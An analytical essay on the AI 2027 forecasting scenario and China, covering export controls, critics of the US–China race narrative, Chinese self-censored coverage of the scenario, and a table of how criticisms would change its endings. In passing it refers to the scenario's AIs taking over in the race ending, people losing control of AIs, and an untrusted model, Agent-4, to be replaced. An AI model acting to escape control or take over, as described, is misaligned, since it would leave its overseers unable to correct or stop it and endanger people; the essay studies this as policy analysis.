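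Triolo cites the export controls of October 2022 as an example of how ideas about AI can influence policy. AI safety researchers developed the idea of "compute governance", or controlling dangerous AI by controlling chips. In his account, American officials turned this general safety idea into a policy aimed at China, and it became one of two main sources of the controls. The other was a wider interest among national security officials in technologies that America could deny its rivals. A widely read scenario could therefore plausibly influence policy too, although it would be hard to separate its effect from that of everything else officials read.

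Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are more concerned about how companies use the race story. They argue that the race to AGI is really between American companies, which point to China when they ask for more energy, looser state regulation and access to copyrighted data. They also think the story makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on AI risks, though China has shown interest in doing so and has set up a counterpart to Western AI safety institutes.

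If the specialists are right that the race is among AI companies, those companies would still be under pressure to keep up with one another even if Washington stopped talking about China. A scenario that exaggerates the Chinese threat could give them an excuse to race without being the reason they do.

American actions may already have changed Chinese politics. Edelman wonders whether the export controls strengthened nationalists in Beijing who wanted to fund a fully domestic chip industry, though he says we may never know. A foreign visitor who spent two weeks discussing AI in China asked what would make Beijing take AGI much more seriously. Most people said they didn't know, but one suggestion was a high-profile American government project, especially one openly meant to secure American dominance. The White House's merger plan in *AI 2027* could be such a project.

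One reply is that describing a danger doesn't endorse it. The race ending of *AI 2027* doesn't make racing look attractive, because the race kills almost everyone. The AI Futures Project says it would be "happiest if America and China stopped racing" and agreed on rules for developing AI. It has since written *AI 2040* to recommend a deal.

That is a good defense of the scenario, but the project's reply to its critics does more than describe a danger. It says that readers who care about the arms race should treat enforcing chip controls as the top priority, and that the US government would put enforcement above Ukraine, Israel and even national defense if it understood the stakes. It points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security has a budget of only about $200 million, and that another $57 million might greatly improve enforcement. It also suggests that if Washington would rather be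 friendly to China, it should use the goodwill to negotiate an AI treaty.

Officials who already want to beat China could easily adopt the advice about enforcement and ignore the treaty. That advice may still be right, since tighter controls would give a cautious American company more time to stop. But a forecaster who bases policy recommendations on a race has to consider how the other country will react to them, even if the forecast is only a warning.

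Triolo also agrees with the writer Jack Wiseman that scenarios like *AI 2027* portray leaders as "extremely cavalier" about the balance of power. He thinks a government is unlikely to do nothing if it believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. He worries most about misunderstandings, because private companies working closely with their governments would hide their progress. He recommends direct talks about AGI between the two countries, Chinese participation in the main industry safety forum, and more open models.

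### How Chinese readers received *AI 2027*

Early Chinese coverage of *AI 2027* provides limited evidence about whether the scenario alarmed people in China. Researchers searched news sites, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs for Chinese-language discussion of it, mostly from April 4 to 7, 2025. Many of the nine items they analyzed in detail left out China's role.

Judging by their descriptions, four of the nine left out the US–China race, four discussed it, and one mentioned it only briefly. The most prominent article appeared on Sina Finance and The Paper, two mainstream news sites. Its timeline covered OpenBrain's AIs and the danger of people losing control of them but did not mention China. A video with Chinese subtitles showed the first 46 minutes of a long interview with two of the scenario's authors and stopped before the part about China.

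A few writers found ways to discuss the sensitive parts. One called the scenario science fiction and then summarized it faithfully, including the theft of the American model. Another wrote "East Big" instead of China. A blogger on Tencent News dropped the rivalry but kept the scenario's line about China waking up in mid-2026, and joked that China had woken up ahead of schedule.

The researchers think the writers probably censored themselves. The *AI 2027* website was still accessible in China without special software, even though one of its endings includes the overthrow of the government. Most of the coverage had a small audience, which may explain why the authorities left it alone. The researchers suggest watching for changes such as consistent blocking of foreign AGI forecasts or an official line on superintelligence, which could mean that Beijing has begun to treat AGI as a security priority.

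The largest discussion of the scenario was a thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, with about 155,000 views. Many commenters thought the scenario was biased against China, and some suspected that its purpose was to influence American policy. A few responded by urging their government to take Taiwan or be tougher on the United States. Triolo fears this kind of reaction, but anonymous comments are weak evidence of what officials think.

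The sample is also small and covers only the first few days. Several of the writers said the report was 76 pages long when it was 71, so they were probably copying from one another. Still, the study suggests that many Chinese readers first encountered *AI 2027* as a story about dangerous AI, without the race against their own country.

### Which criticisms would change an ending

The table sorts the main criticisms by their effect on China in *AI 2027*.

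| Criticism | China becomes | Effect on the endings |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing doesn't want AGI, or won't pool its companies' chips | Weaker | Removes the main argument for racing |
| China is better at copying than at risky research | Weaker | Small, as long as DeepCent can steal models |
| Beijing is already committed to AGI | Stronger | Small, unless it pools more than two-thirds of its chips |
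| Chinese methods need much less compute | Stronger | Could erase OpenBrain's lead if Americans can't copy them |
| Export controls speed up China's chip industry | Stronger, mainly in the 2030s | None in 2027 |
| AGI needs robots and physical experience | Stronger | Delays or prevents both |

Doubts about whether China would pool its compute matter most. In the scenario, China has 10% of world compute in August 2027 and OpenBrain has 20%. If China's largest AI company had only a fifth of the country's compute, or 2% of the world's, OpenBrain would have ten times as many chips. If China still stole Agent-2 in February 2027, OpenBrain would be almost six months ahead in October instead of about two, by the method used earlier for different chip shares. At that chip ratio, the Chinese company would need almost five years to match October's Agent-4.

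Even if Beijing pooled its chips as soon as it learned about Agent-4, giving one company 10% of the world's compute overnight, that company would still need about 11 months to match Agent-4. OpenBrain could replace Agent-4 with an AI it trusted in about six months, using only its own chips. Unless China stole another model in the meantime, the committee could therefore slow down without a merger or an attack on China, and competition with China would not be a reason to race.

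The opposite error would matter just as much. In its reply to critics, the AI Futures Project put China's share of world compute at 15%. If China instead had that share and Beijing pooled all of it, OpenBrain would be only about one month ahead in October, and DeepCent would match Agent-4 about six weeks later. OpenBrain would then fall behind during a slowdown, even with a merger. The same could happen if DeepCent had secret methods that made each of its chips twice as productive. The evidence for such extensive pooling is weaker than the evidence against any pooling at all, and secret methods tend to leak.

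Triolo's point about cavalier leaders would also change the race ending, even if China's strength stayed the same. In that ending, the Americans reject China's offer of a pause because they are winning, and China doesn't launch a major attack before the AIs take over. More cautious American leaders might accept the offer, and more frightened Chinese leaders might attack Taiwan or American data centers before offering a pause.
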